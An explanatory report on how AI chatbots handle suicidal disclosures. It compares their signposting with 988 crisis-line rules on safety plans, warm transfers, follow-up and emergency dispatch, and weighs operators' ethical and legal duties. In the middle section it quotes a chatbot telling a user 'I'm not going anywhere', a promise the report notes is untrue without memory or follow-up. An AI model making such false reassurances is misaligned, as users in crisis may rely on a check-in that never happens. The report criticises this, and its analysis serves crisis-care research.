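# Referral, warm handoff and continuity of care when a conversational AI cannot follow up

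## What an assistant can and cannot do after a user discloses a crisis

People in suicidal or other acute distress now tell AI chatbots about it, and the chatbots nearly always respond by recommending a crisis line. A crisis line is a phone, text or chat service that connects people with a trained person. In the United States, people can reach the main one by calling or texting 988. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliable this first response is, using 2,550 scripted conversations run in September 2026 with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each conversation opened with a disclosure, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to a stated intent to act. The chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of them they did so in the first reply.

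A human counsellor who gives a caller a clinic's number can also ring the clinic, stay on the line until someone answers, and phone the caller again a few days later. A chatbot usually cannot do any of this, partly because of how language models work but mostly because of how its operator has set it up. The operator is the company that runs the assistant and decides what it can remember, whom it can contact and what it says in a crisis.

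### How many people disclose

The usual figure for the scale of the problem comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025), which estimated that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so this is about 1.2 million people a week, the number that the Australian Psychological Society published a few days later. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but this percentage isn't directly comparable with the first because it counts messages rather than people and includes implicit signs.

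Both numbers are uncertain. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small changes in method can change the estimate a lot, and that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases. Suppose a detector catches 99% of true cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 1,500 (0.15%) would be true cases, and the detector would find 1,485 of them. It would also wrongly flag 9,985 other people, so only about 13% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI did not publish its actual error rates with the estimate, so outsiders cannot tell whether 1.2 million is too high or too low, or by how much.

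DT Next's *Moral hazard* criticised the release for leaving out earlier figures, without which nobody can tell whether things are improving. No later estimate seems to have replaced the 0.15% figure. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, by Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, still relied on it in November 2026. A current head count would need an updated percentage and user total, and would still cover only one company's product.

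### Why a language model keeps nothing

A language model generates each reply piece by piece from the text the product gives it, and doing so does not change the model. When the user writes a second message, the product sends it to the model along with the first message and the first reply. The conversation seems continuous because the product resends the earlier text each time.

*Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes the default interface as "stateless, so you send the full conversation history with each request". Developers can also write the assistant's earlier replies themselves. The model receives only this text, so it continues from an invented reply as it would from a real one.

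Information persists between requests only if someone has built a place to store it. OpenAI's developer documentation likewise calls each request "independent and stateless", but the company offers a stored conversation that a product can resume across sessions and devices, and it saves single responses for 30 days by default. Anthropic is testing conversation threads that expire five minutes after the last request. A saved transcript affects a later reply only if the product includes it, or a summary of it, in the new request. The context window limits how much text a model can handle in one request, so a product with months of a user's chats on file may have to choose what to include.

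If a user discloses a crisis on Monday and opens a new chat on Tuesday, the model has no record of the disclosure unless the product supplies something from Monday. The model also doesn't run between messages, so no process detects that a user has stopped replying. In one of the conversations that Nepal and colleagues recorded, the scripted user turned down a crisis line and Claude Opus 5 replied, "Okay. I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." In the bare setup they tested, that was true only while the user kept writing.

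A stateless assistant is one that keeps nothing from one conversation to the next and cannot contact the user on its own initiative. The term describes the product, not the model, because the same model can power a stateless assistant in one app and an assistant with memory in another.

### Four capacities that people run together

Forgetting is one of four separate limits on what a chatbot can do in a crisis. Complaints often focus on it, but fixing it would not remove the other three.

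The first capacity is carrying information between sessions. In May 2026, OpenAI added a narrow form of this for dangerous situations. It uses short notes, which *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safety summaries.

The ability to start contact is separate from the ability to remember a conversation. It requires a timer, an address or notification channel, and the user's permission. It requires little memory, because a message sent 24 hours after every flagged chat depends only on a record of the flag. An assistant with a complete record of last night's conversation may still have no way to send a message this morning.

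An assistant can connect a user to a live person only if someone is on duty and has agreed to take the contact. That depends far more on staffing and partnerships than on software. A button that dials 988 comes close, but the user makes the call alone, and the assistant cannot introduce them or tell whether anyone answered.

The last of the four, learning what happened afterwards, may be the hardest because other people have the information. An operator can log a tap on a phone link, but the user may tap it and never speak to anyone, or may dial the number on another phone. To know the outcome, the operator needs either an answer from the user or a report from the service that received them, and a report from the service raises questions of consent.

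### The ladder of help

Helpers can do more or less for a person whom they cannot look after themselves. In order of effort, the main options are these.

| Rung | What the helper does | Which capacities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signposting | Shows a phone number, link or list of services and does no more | None of the four |
| Tailored referral | Asks about the person's situation and recommends a service or person that fits it | None within one conversation; carried information if it draws on earlier ones |
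| Warm transfer | Introduces the person to the next helper over a live connection, with the needed information, and stays until contact is made | A live channel, and confirmation that contact happened |
| Follow-up contact | Calls or writes later to see how the person is and whether they reached care | Starting contact, carried information, and learning what happened |

The levels of support are not strictly a ladder, since a helper can follow up after only signposting. Referral covers any recommendation to contact a particular person or service outside the conversation. Nepal and colleagues used an even broader definition that included advice to be near another person. Their near-perfect score for first replies therefore shows that chatbots provide the lowest level of support, but it provides little evidence about higher levels.

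The big products routinely signpost users to outside help. Anthropic says that on Claude's website, a classifier, a small model that scans the conversation for signs of risk, triggers a banner that points to helplines. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) sets out referrals by country: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere.

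A tailored referral is more useful than a generic one. Someone whose parents are asleep in the next room may be unable to speak aloud but able to text. Someone else may prefer writing to a sister over contacting a stranger, and the assistant can help word the message. A stateless assistant can tailor a referral within one conversation by asking questions and paying attention to the answers. It can help with a safety plan in the same way. This is a short written list of warning signs, coping steps, people to contact and ways to make the surroundings safer. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, point out that telling someone to call 988 does not amount to such a plan. Anthropic offers a digital safety plan alongside its helplines. Saving the plan also partly solves the memory problem, because the user keeps the information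 instead of the assistant.

In a warm transfer, the live form of a warm handoff, the helper stays until the person reaches the receiver. A chatbot cannot do this unless its operator has built a connection to the receiving service. In a cold transfer, the helper passes the person on without speaking to the receiver or checking that contact was made. Saltz and Leibowicz ask whether a chatbot is capable of a warm handoff at all. It can supply part of one, such as a summary that the user pastes into a crisis line's chat window. In early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that escalated suicide and self-harm cases to direct human support.

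### Why the first answer is often no

A referral helps only if the person takes it up, and people with suicidal thoughts often do not. People with stronger suicidal thoughts tend to refuse or avoid help, a pattern psychologists call help negation. Wilson and Deane (2010), in *Help-Negation and Suicidal Ideation*, asked 302 Australian university students about their suicidal thoughts and whom they would turn to for help. Students with more suicidal thoughts were less inclined to go to family, friends or professionals, and more inclined to go to no one. Depressive symptoms strengthened both the reluctance to go to family and friends and the inclination to go to no one.

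Those were intentions reported mostly by young women, not behaviour. *Help Negation After Acute Suicidal Crisis* provides firmer evidence by comparing suicidal patients who completed treatment with others who withdrew once the immediate crisis had passed, either before treatment formally began or within its first two days. Those who withdrew were a high-risk group. If the same holds online, a user who feels calmer and ends the conversation may still be at risk.

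The effect is modest and does not hold for everyone. *Suicide literacy, suicide stigma, and help-seeking attitudes among men* found that, among men at an Irish university, each extra point on a suicide risk scale was associated with a 0.15-point lower score for attitudes to seeking help (standard deviation 4.5). The relation may reverse in older people. The review *Suicide Risk Help-Seeking Among Middle- to Old-Age Adults* lists current or past suicidal thoughts, plans and attempts among the factors associated with more help-seeking.

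Chatbot users have further reasons to decline that look less like a symptom. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected written accounts from 53 adults who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis because they had no access to a professional or feared burdening other people. For them, a crisis line is either another person to burden or something they have already considered. Some people also avoid helplines because they fear a police visit or an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital, as Saltz and Leibowicz heard from people with experience of suicidal crises.

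Nepal and colleagues conclude that users can be expected to refuse a crisis referral at least once. An assistant therefore needs a way to respond to a refusal within the same conversation, since it may not get another. The natural next step would be to ask what stands in the way of getting help. Chatbots asked this in only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies in which they kept urging outside help after a refusal. Lack of memory or of a phone connection cannot explain the low rate, because asking requires neither.

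### One disclosure at 2 a.m.

Suppose a man in Ohio opens a chat at 2 a.m. on a Tuesday and writes that he has thought about killing himself. The assistant gives him the 988 number. He says he would rather keep talking, does so for 25 minutes, and closes the app. That evening he opens a new chat and asks for help writing care instructions for his dog.

In a stateless chat, the assistant can help only during those 25 minutes. The product resends the conversation with each message, so a reply at 2:20 can use what he wrote at 2:02. The assistant can ask why he does not want to call, suggest texting, help him write to his sister, and draft a safety plan for him to save. After the chat ends at 2:25, it cannot find out whether he calls 988. The later request about the dog arrives without the earlier conversation, so the sensible reply is a list of feeding times.

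If the product has a memory, it can place a brief note on the previous night's conversation before the new request, and the two look different together than they do separately. The reply can then ask how he has been since last night, whether he contacted anyone, and why someone else will be looking after the dog. The note helps only if he opens the app again, and even then his own word is the only evidence of whether he called. Notes can also be wrong. OpenAI's safety summaries averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in its internal tests, and an error could make an ordinary holiday arrangement look like a warning sign.

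A human reviewer can act even if the user does not return to the chat. The closest existing arrangement is an optional feature described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). It works only if the user has already named a contact and that person has accepted. When automated monitoring flags a chat, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and a trained reviewer looks at the case, with a target of under an hour. If the contact is notified, they receive a short message saying that self-harm came up in a concerning way and suggesting that they check in. The message includes none of the user's words, and a contact who receives it at 3 a.m. may well be asleep. The reviewer does not join the chat or connect the user to a counsellor. The process as OpenAI describes it ends with the notification, so the reviewer does not learn whether the contact reached the user.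 Under the policy OpenAI stated in August 2025, the company would not refer the user to the police either.

Reviewers also have to keep up with the flags. At the hypothetical detector's false-alarm rate, every million enrolled users would produce nearly 10,000 false flags a week, and a person would have to read each one within the hour. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review. Chakarian (2026), in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, covered a report in October that the related alerts for teenagers' accounts had not reached the parents.

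## How crisis lines transfer and follow up

In the United States, people whom chatbots send to 988 reach a network of more than 200 independently run crisis centres. The nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health (2026) administers the network for the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), the federal mental health agency, and announced in May that it had won the role for another five years. The network has written rules for most steps of a contact. These rules are good evidence of what a trained helper is expected to do for a stranger in a suicidal crisis, but weaker evidence of what counsellors actually do.

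### From the greeting to the safety plan

A caller hears a greeting, a short menu and some music while the system looks for a counsellor. According to *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the system sends calls to a centre near the caller's approximate location but still sorts texts by area code and chats by the zip code the person types. If someone moved from Ohio to Oregon and kept their number, their texts will therefore go to a counsellor in Ohio. SAMHSA plans to fix this by April 2027. If no local counsellor answers within about two minutes, or five for texts and chats, the contact goes to a national backup centre, whose staff know less about services where the person lives.

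A 988 counsellor sees the person's phone number or, in a chat, their IP address. According to SAMHSA's *988 Frequently Asked Questions*, the counsellor knows nothing else about who or where the person is, and nobody has to give a name to get help.

Under the 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024), counsellors must ask about suicide in every conversation, whatever the person called about. The accompanying guide, the 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, sets two prompt questions, one about "any thoughts of suicide in the past few days, including today" and the other "Have you taken any action to harm yourself today?" Counsellors can use their own words if they get the same information, and they should ask within roughly the first five minutes, or five to seven messages into a chat. Asking about the past few days lets someone start with earlier thoughts if they aren't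 ready to talk about today's. Counsellors use the question about action to find out whether it is safe to continue the conversation.

If the person has harmed themselves that day, the counsellor first finds out whether a suicide attempt is in progress. If the person has had suicidal thoughts, the counsellor must carry out a safety assessment. It covers the person's desire to die, their intent, their capability (such as past attempts or having the means at hand) and their buffers (the people and commitments that help keep them alive).

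The answers then shape the safety plan, which also includes distractions and professional supports. According to the guide, counsellors should focus on the parts that match the risks the person has described. For example, someone who mentions pills in the bathroom needs to talk about the pills before talking about distractions. The guide describes the plan as a discussion that should "ideally" end in a written document, so after a phone call it may exist only in the caller's memory.

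Two-thirds of callers said they had worked out a plan with their counsellor, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026). Callers with a plan were more likely to say that 988 had helped and had kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The plan may not be the reason, since callers who get on well with their counsellor are probably more likely both to finish a plan and to feel helped.

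### The second conversation

Follow-up was recommended in the network from 2012 and became compulsory in 2023. Under the 988 Lifeline's 2025 minimum standards, a centre must provide it for people who have had suicidal or homicidal thoughts within the past 24 hours. It must offer two follow-up conversations and make at least three attempts to reach the person. The first follow-up contact should come within 24 to 72 hours of the original contact.

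Under the 988 Lifeline's earlier requirements (2023), the counsellor asks for consent and for good times to call. If the person doesn't pick up, at least one of the three attempts should fall on a different day, in case they were unexpectedly away. On the follow-up call, the counsellor asks how the person is, assesses suicide risk again, reviews the safety plan and changes it if necessary, coordinates with other providers, and helps with any service the person still needs. Someone who needs more support but does not want to go to an emergency room may get a call in less than 24 hours.

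In 2023 the Lifeline network as a whole could follow up only by telephone. Counsellors therefore had to offer a phone call to people who had chosen to text, although centres with their own texting systems could use those. The Lifeline acknowledged that a call might not appeal to these people. The 2025 standards do not specify a channel for follow-up.

If the man in Ohio who opened a chatbot at 2 a.m. on Tuesday had texted 988 instead, a counsellor should have asked permission to phone him, probably on Wednesday or Thursday. He could have refused, and people can also decline any referral to another service. The 988 Lifeline bars centres from treating the conversation as an intake interview for another programme. Centres must keep a list of referral services and review it at least once a year. They must also be able to make warm transfers and to accept them from outside organisations.

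There seems to be no 2026 edition of these standards, and the Suicide Safety Policy passed its review date of 27 May 2026 without a published revision. The administrator's federal terms did change, however. SAMHSA's *FY 2026 Cooperative Agreement for 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Administrator* extends follow-up to anyone who expressed thoughts of self-harm or had an overdose, whether or not they meant to die. The administrator now needs SAMHSA's approval to change the follow-up standards or the definition of imminent risk. It must also collect data on whether people used their referrals and whether they engaged in treatment, which is the information a chatbot's operator finds hardest to get.

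### Moving a caller between 911 and 988

The most detailed instructions for a warm transfer come from the emergency-call side, in the *Standard for 9-1-1/988 Interactions* (2025) from the National Emergency Number Association (NENA). The standard is voluntary, but it uses "shall" and "must" for absolute requirements, "should" for instructions that allow exceptions for good reason, and "may" for optional steps.

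When a 911 caller is in great distress but needs neither an ambulance nor the police, the dispatcher must explain what 988 is and get the caller's consent before transferring the call. Once a counsellor is on the line, the dispatcher should give the name of the 911 centre, a callback number, an incident number, a description of the situation, the caller's name, number and location, and anything known about safety at the scene. The counsellor also needs to know whether responders are already on their way, and whether the dispatcher will stay on the line while the counsellor works out what the caller needs. The dispatcher normally drops off as soon as the counsellor has this information.

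When the danger is great enough that 988 has to involve 911, the counsellor generally stays with the caller while a supervisor or colleague contacts the 911 centre, so the caller doesn't have to be put on hold. Whoever contacts 911 should explain why the counsellor thinks the danger is immediate, including the caller's plan, its timing and any steps already taken, and say whether the caller has agreed to involve 911. If the caller is willing to give their location to the dispatcher directly, the counsellor may transfer them instead, but must warn the dispatcher before leaving the line.

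NENA strongly advises 911 and 988 against cold transfers. It gives little argument for this, but its definition of a warm transfer includes one reason, which is that callers do not have to repeat themselves. NENA also instructs both services not to disconnect when it is unclear whether the caller will go on to contact the better-suited service, which is more directly relevant to signposting by chatbots.

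As an exception, signposting works better than a transfer when a 988 caller turns out to have chest pain or a burglar in the house. The counsellor can tell the caller to hang up and dial 911 when it is safe to do so, because a direct call gives the dispatcher a location faster and a transfer might lose it.

Local guidance can be looser. *9-1-1/9-8-8 Transfer Recommendations*, from California's state emergency office (Cal OES), has the dispatcher inform the caller of the transfer and attempt a warm handoff "when feasible", but doesn't mention asking for consent. It also includes a useful precaution, telling callers before the transfer that they can call, text or chat with 988 themselves if the line drops.

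Text sessions are harder to transfer than calls. When NENA published the standard in January 2025, nobody could transfer one to or from 988. If a texter or chatter is at imminent risk and the 988 and 911 platforms cannot connect, the 988 centre must contact the 911 centre and pass on the information, and the 911 centre must confirm receipt. NENA strongly recommends that the agency in touch with the person keep the conversation going in the meantime. This relay preserves most of what makes a transfer warm, because the person stays in one chat while someone else passes on the information.

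### Imminent risk and dispatch without consent

Under the 988 Lifeline's guide, a person is at imminent risk only if the counsellor believes, from what they have learned, that without action the person is likely to seriously harm or kill themselves in the very near future. Suicidal thoughts alone, even longstanding ones, do not meet this standard, but a stated desire and intent to die, combined with the capability to carry it out, may be enough.

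The counsellor must then look for the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe, such as a friend coming over, a visit from a mobile crisis team of mental health workers, or the person taking themselves to an emergency department. Sending police or an ambulance without the person's agreement is a last resort, for when the person remains unwilling or unable to act on their own safety despite these efforts, or when an attempt is already in progress. A person standing on a bridge has in one sense already acted, but counsellors must still try to make them safer before calling anyone. If they call 911, it may ask the phone carrier or internet provider for a precise location, which 988 does not have.

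The 988 Lifeline's policy requires a supervisor to be available whenever a centre is open. Supervisors must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours, and the guide's review form covers whether the counsellor tried to get consent and had exhausted the other options. The centre must also confirm that responders reached the person, for instance by staying on the line until they arrive or by ringing the 911 centre with the incident number. If it cannot confirm this, it must keep trying and record what it did.

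Dispatch is rare across all calls but common when counsellors judge the risk to be imminent. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024), published by the network's administrator, reports dispatches in 2.0% of nearly two million calls to reporting centres over the fiscal years 2020 to 2023. Among the 66,209 calls that counsellors judged to involve imminent risk, 25.3% led to a dispatch with the person's consent and 24.8% to one without it. In another 8.4%, responders could not find the person. Across all calls, about one in 120 led to a dispatch without consent.

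The 988 Lifeline's *Does Vibrant use police intervention for callers, texters and chatters* assures the public that over half of dispatches have the caller's consent. In Drapeau's main group of centres, the recorded consent rate is 51% if people whom responders could not find are excluded, and 43% if they are included. The underlying data are also patchy. Centres record dispatches and imminent-risk calls separately, so the two may not match exactly, and the number of reporting centres fell from 84 in the last quarter they were paid to report to 20 two years later. Practice also differs widely between centres. In a 2007 sample, one centre sent emergency services on 0.5% of its calls and another on 8.5%.

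Trans Lifeline, a peer-support line for trans people, opposes the practice and is its sharpest critic. Its report *The Problem with 988*, by Leigh, Latty and colleagues, draws on 210 survey responses and 26 interviews with people who had lived through mental health crises. Some interviewees described police violence, forced hospitalisation and assault after a hotline sent responders. Others had learned to limit what they told counsellors. One would first deny any danger, even when actively suicidal, and then try to reveal just enough for the counsellor to take the call seriously. If many callers understate their risk because responders might be sent, counsellors will be less able to judge when to send them.

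Leigh and colleagues also doubt the 2% figure, citing a 2022 survey of crisis centres in 31 states. In the 21 states that reported on police dispatch, centres sent police on an average of 3.6% of calls, and on 17.3% in the highest state. But the survey included centres outside 988, and the median state reported 2.0%, so a few states pulled the average up. Their complaint about secrecy is better supported. Federal officials took up to two years to give a partial reply to their requests for dispatch data, and that reply contained nothing about dispatch. Drapeau's paper does give numbers, though only for centres that chose to report. Leigh and colleagues overstate the rules when they write that a finding of imminent risk obliges the counsellor to start an emergency intervention. The policy requires counsellors to try less invasive options first, and in Drapeau's data about four in ten imminent-risk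 calls ended without a dispatch.

Crisis lines have also done too little. When researchers listened in on calls to an earlier US hotline network in 2003 and 2004, they heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Drapeau recounts that the centres sent emergency services to six of them. In eight cases the caller changed their mind, and in ten the counsellor started no rescue. The Lifeline's rules on imminent risk grew out of that finding. Someone who has taken an overdose and is losing consciousness cannot collaborate on a plan, and a ban on dispatch without consent would leave that person alone. The case for dispatch is much weaker when people are conscious, able to talk and refusing help. For them, we cannot tell from Drapeau's figures or Trans Lifeline's interviews whether dispatch prevents more deaths than it causes by keeping people from calling.

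In a 2023 poll of 5,052 US adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that using 988 would bring the police and 40% that they would be forced to go to hospital. If a user gives either fear as a reason for not calling, a chatbot should take it seriously. It can explain that dispatch is rare overall but much more likely if the counsellor thinks an attempt is close, and that a caller does not have to give a name.

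### A line that does not show the caller's number

By contrast, volunteers at Samaritans, which serves the United Kingdom and Ireland, cannot see a caller's number or an emailer's address. They leave decisions to callers and support the ones callers make. They may pass information to an ambulance service or another agency if the caller is under 18, cannot understand the risks, or loses consciousness during the call, but only if the caller has shared something that identifies them.

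A volunteer cannot ring an anonymous caller back to ask how they are, and a caller who passes out without having given an address may get no help. Samaritans' *Privacy statement* does allow for a return call in some circumstances, as part of an agreed support plan, and the charity then records the details it needs. Unlike the 988 standards, it does not promise a return call to everyone with suicidal thoughts.

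CALM, another British helpline, sets a similar limit. Under its *Helpline confidentiality policy*, staff will call emergency services without consent for someone who is carrying out a suicide plan, but only if that person has already given the necessary details. Whether a helpline intervenes without consent depends on its policy rather than its country, since Samaritans NYC, a hotline in New York, uses no caller ID and sends nobody without the caller's consent.

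### Which steps a chatbot could copy

Much of a 988 conversation is asking, listening and writing things down, which a chatbot can attempt by itself. The later steps depend on other people or on information about the user.

| Step | Chatbot alone, in one conversation | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the two prompt questions | Yes | Nothing |
| Explore desire, intent, capability and buffers | Yes, but with no supervisor to consult | Staff, if a person is to check the judgment |
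| Write a safety plan | Yes | Nothing |
| Ask consent to a referral and explain what will happen | Yes | Accurate facts about the service |
| Warm transfer | No; it can draft the introduction | An agreement with the crisis line, a live channel, and the user's rough location to find the right centre |
| Relay between text platforms | No | An agreement, someone to carry the message, and details that identify the user |
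| Follow-up contact | No | Consent and a way to reach the user; an agreement too if the crisis line is to make the contact |
| Emergency dispatch, and checking that help arrived | No; it can urge the user to call 911 | Staff, a route to the right 911 centre, and a location |

A chatbot has a small advantage over a phone counsellor with the written plan, because the user can save the text. The assessment needs more care. Leigh and colleagues cite a review of 50 years of research in which professionals' assessments predicted later suicide no better than chance. A chatbot that has asked about intent and means should therefore use the answers to decide what to talk about and what to put in the plan, not to declare a user safe.

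988 centres must accept warm transfers from outside, and this duty may extend to AI companies. The 988 Lifeline's minimum standards neither mention nor exclude them. NENA defines a warm transfer as one employee passing a call and its information to another, so it is unclear whether an introduction written by a chatbot would count. A chatbot's operator could avoid this question by employing people to make the introductions.

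988 sends calls to a centre near the caller, so a call placed through an operator's own switchboard could reach a counsellor near the switchboard instead. Cal OES suggests that 911 and 988 centres agree on procedures for using the crisis centres' direct ten-digit numbers, and an operator would probably need a similar agreement. Any project run through the 988 administrator would also need approval from SAMHSA, which must approve all of the administrator's uses of artificial intelligence.

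To follow up with someone, a 988 counsellor needs their consent, a phone number and a good time to call, but not their legal name. Many chatbot operators already have the user's email address or can send notifications through an app, so they could check in the next day without collecting new identifying information or involving a partner organisation. However, someone would have to be ready to respond, particularly if the user says things have got worse.

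Dispatch is different because it needs a location, and a user who knows that the operator can send police to their door may leave things out, as some hotline callers do. An operator could follow Samaritans and act only on details the user has chosen to share, but it then couldn't send an ambulance to a user who stops replying during an overdose and has never said where they are.

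## Arguments about what an assistant owes the user

The 988 network's standards require counsellors to phone suicidal callers again, but chatbot operators have no comparable set of standards. The closest equivalents are a few statutes, such as the California and New York laws on companion chatbots that *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) summarises, which centre on detecting suicidal users and referring them to crisis services. Arguments that operators owe users more than this have to rest on ethics, the common law, or the codes of the helping professions. Because a chatbot cannot be sued, a duty of "the assistant" here means a standard that its operator should make it meet.

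### Whether a duty needs the ability

People can only be obliged to do what they are able to do, a principle philosophers call "ought implies can". A stateless assistant cannot send a message the next morning, so on this principle it cannot have a duty to send one. The argument is sound as far as it goes. It would be unreasonable to mark down a reply because the model did not contact the user the next day.

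The operator is in a different position, because it decided what the assistant can do. A clinic that chooses to open without a telephone is still responsible for failing to call its patients. If nobody holds the operator accountable for the limits it chose, the user bears the consequences. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes an "accountability gap" when chatbots stand in for care, in which people who may already be vulnerable have to interpret the advice and limit the harm themselves.

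This reply is incomplete, though, because almost any company could build some way of helping people in crisis, and few would say that the maker of a note-taking app must. Chatbot operators differ from that maker in what they know and in what their products do. OpenAI's own estimate implies that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. The owner of a search engine also knows that suicidal people use it, but a search engine doesn't ask them how they are feeling. A chatbot answers a disclosure with sympathy and questions, which invite the person to disclose more.

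Thomas Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, argues in *Chatbot Safety* that there is little evidence that displaying 988 works. He calls on operators to provide warm handoffs, staff who schedule appointments, and systems that can alert a human when someone is at high risk.

The operator's duty to provide each capacity should depend partly on its cost. A next-day message is cheap to send, but a live channel to a counsellor is expensive, and the crisis line bears much of that cost. If a tenth of the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate accepted a transfer, crisis lines around the world would receive 120,000 more contacts a week. An operator that built the channel without paying for counsellors could lengthen the wait for everyone else. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviewed the clinical psychologist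 Ursula Whiteside, who wants chatbot companies to put part of their funding into services like 988 so that people are ready to take direct handoffs.

The argument also does not cover someone who runs a freely downloaded model on their own laptop, since they have no operator and nobody else is in a position to follow up.

### The rule about beginning to help

American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger. A passer-by who watches someone drown may be contemptible, but is not usually liable. But a person who voluntarily starts to help takes on a duty to use due care, as a South Carolina court put it in *Carson v. Adgar*.

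Courts often take the details from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law published by the American Law Institute. Section 323 covers a person who undertakes, free or for payment, to provide services that they should recognise as necessary for someone else's protection. If they fail to take reasonable care and physical harm results, they are liable if their carelessness increased the risk of the harm or if the harm happened because the other person relied on them.

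Section 324 covers a person who had no duty to help but "takes charge of another who is helpless". That person must take reasonable care while in charge. They are also liable for bodily harm if they stop helping and doing so leaves the other person worse off than when they took charge.

An official comment on section 323 says that a helper need not carry on indefinitely or do everything in their power, and can normally stop at any time unless their help has put the other person in a worse position. The Illinois Supreme Court relied on this comment in *Bell v. Hutsell* (2011), a case about two parents who had told their son that they would not tolerate drinking at his party. According to the complaint, they watched teenagers drink and did nothing, and an 18-year-old guest died in a car crash after leaving. The court found no duty because the parents had never begun to enforce their rule, and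 no guest had relied on it, since they had announced it only to their son.

The court contrasted this with an earlier Illinois case, *Wakulich v. Mraz*, in which two brothers allegedly moved an unconscious 16-year-old girl to another room, checked on her occasionally, and stopped others from calling 911. She died the next day. The brothers owed her a duty of care because they had taken "complete and exclusive charge" of her.

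A chatbot conversation rarely resembles the *Wakulich* case, because the user is usually conscious and the chatbot cannot stop anyone from phoning for help. Section 323 fits better, particularly its condition about reliance. The parents' promise in *Bell* never reached the guests, but a chatbot makes its promises directly to the person who may act on them. A user who decides not to text his sister because the chatbot said it would check in tomorrow has relied on a check-in that will not happen.

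Increased risk is harder to show, because it depends on what the user would otherwise have done. Someone who would have spoken to nobody is probably no worse off for having seen a hotline number. But a man who would have woken his wife may well be worse off if he talked to a chatbot until the urge to tell her had passed.

Courts have been reluctant to apply these sections to ordinary people. In *Filter v. McCabe* (1998), from the Bucks County Court of Common Pleas in Pennsylvania, a host splashed water on a guest who had hit his head, put him to bed and called nobody. The guest suffered permanent brain damage. The court dismissed the claim, partly because the host had no medical training and no apparent reason to foresee the injury. It counted 104 Pennsylvania cases that applied section 323, including 43 about medical malpractice or hospitals and none about an ordinary layperson. It also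 feared that liability would harm the way neighbours help each other. A chatbot operator has a weaker claim to this leniency because it runs a business and the user has often stated the danger in writing.

As an ethical principle, the rule gives operators good reason to avoid making false promises or displacing better help, but much less reason to build anything new. It may even discourage them from building, because in Illinois a volunteer's duty extends only as far as what they undertook, and a company whose chatbot only gives a phone number has undertaken very little.

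### Codes written for therapists

Therapists owe their clients much more. The American Counseling Association's draft *ACA Code of Ethics*, released for comment in spring 2026, forbids counsellors to abandon or neglect clients. Its glossary defines abandonment as ending a counselling relationship inappropriately or arbitrarily in a way that puts the client at risk. The association planned to publish a final version in the fall, so the wording may have changed.

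Psychologists must similarly discuss the ending of therapy with the client beforehand and suggest other providers where appropriate, under normal circumstances, according to the American Psychological Association standard quoted in The Trust's *Risk Management*. A psychologist who ends therapy for lack of the necessary skills must still attend to the client's continuing needs, according to the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment*. Dike (2023), who chaired the American Psychiatric Association's ethics committee, wrote that patients' safety remains an ethical mandate whatever the reason for ending treatment.

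None of these rules literally covers a chatbot. The counsellors' draft defines counselling as "a professional relationship" and a client as someone who seeks, or is referred to, a counsellor's professional services. A person typing to a general-purpose assistant has neither sought those services nor been referred to them.

Applying counsellors' rules to chatbots could also do harm. Under the counsellors' draft, a counsellor who isn't competent to help must suggest alternatives, and "If clients decline the suggested referrals, counselors discontinue the relationship." A chatbot that followed this rule would end the conversation with anyone who refused to call 988. The rule makes sense for a counsellor, who can usually name a better-qualified colleague and has time to prepare the client for the change. But a chatbot user who refuses the only service offered may have nobody else available to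 talk to. The reasons for the ban on abandonment apply to chatbots better than the referral rule does. A person in danger depends on the helper for the moment, and ending the conversation suddenly can add to that danger.

The California Supreme Court's *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) concerned helpers who were neither strangers nor therapists. Kenneth Nally, aged 24, had talked about his depression with pastors at his church. After a suicide attempt, he told two of them in hospital that he was sorry he had survived, and they did not pass this on. He killed himself less than three weeks later. His parents argued that the pastors should have referred him to a psychiatrist.

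The court refused to impose a general duty to refer on counsellors who are not therapists. It reasoned that knowing of a danger does not by itself create a duty to prevent it, and that earlier California cases had imposed such a duty only on hospitals and psychiatrists treating suicidal patients. The pastors' link to the death was also weak, because five physicians and a psychiatrist had examined Nally after his attempt. The court worried that a duty to refer might stifle free counselling, and that people might stop confiding in anyone if they thought doing so could lead to involuntary commitment.

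The last worry applies fully to chatbots, but the others apply less, because a chatbot operator is not a volunteer and some users have told no doctor at all. The majority also left open whether counsellors who present themselves as professionals could be liable. That could matter more for an app sold as psychological support, such as Ash, than for a general-purpose assistant.

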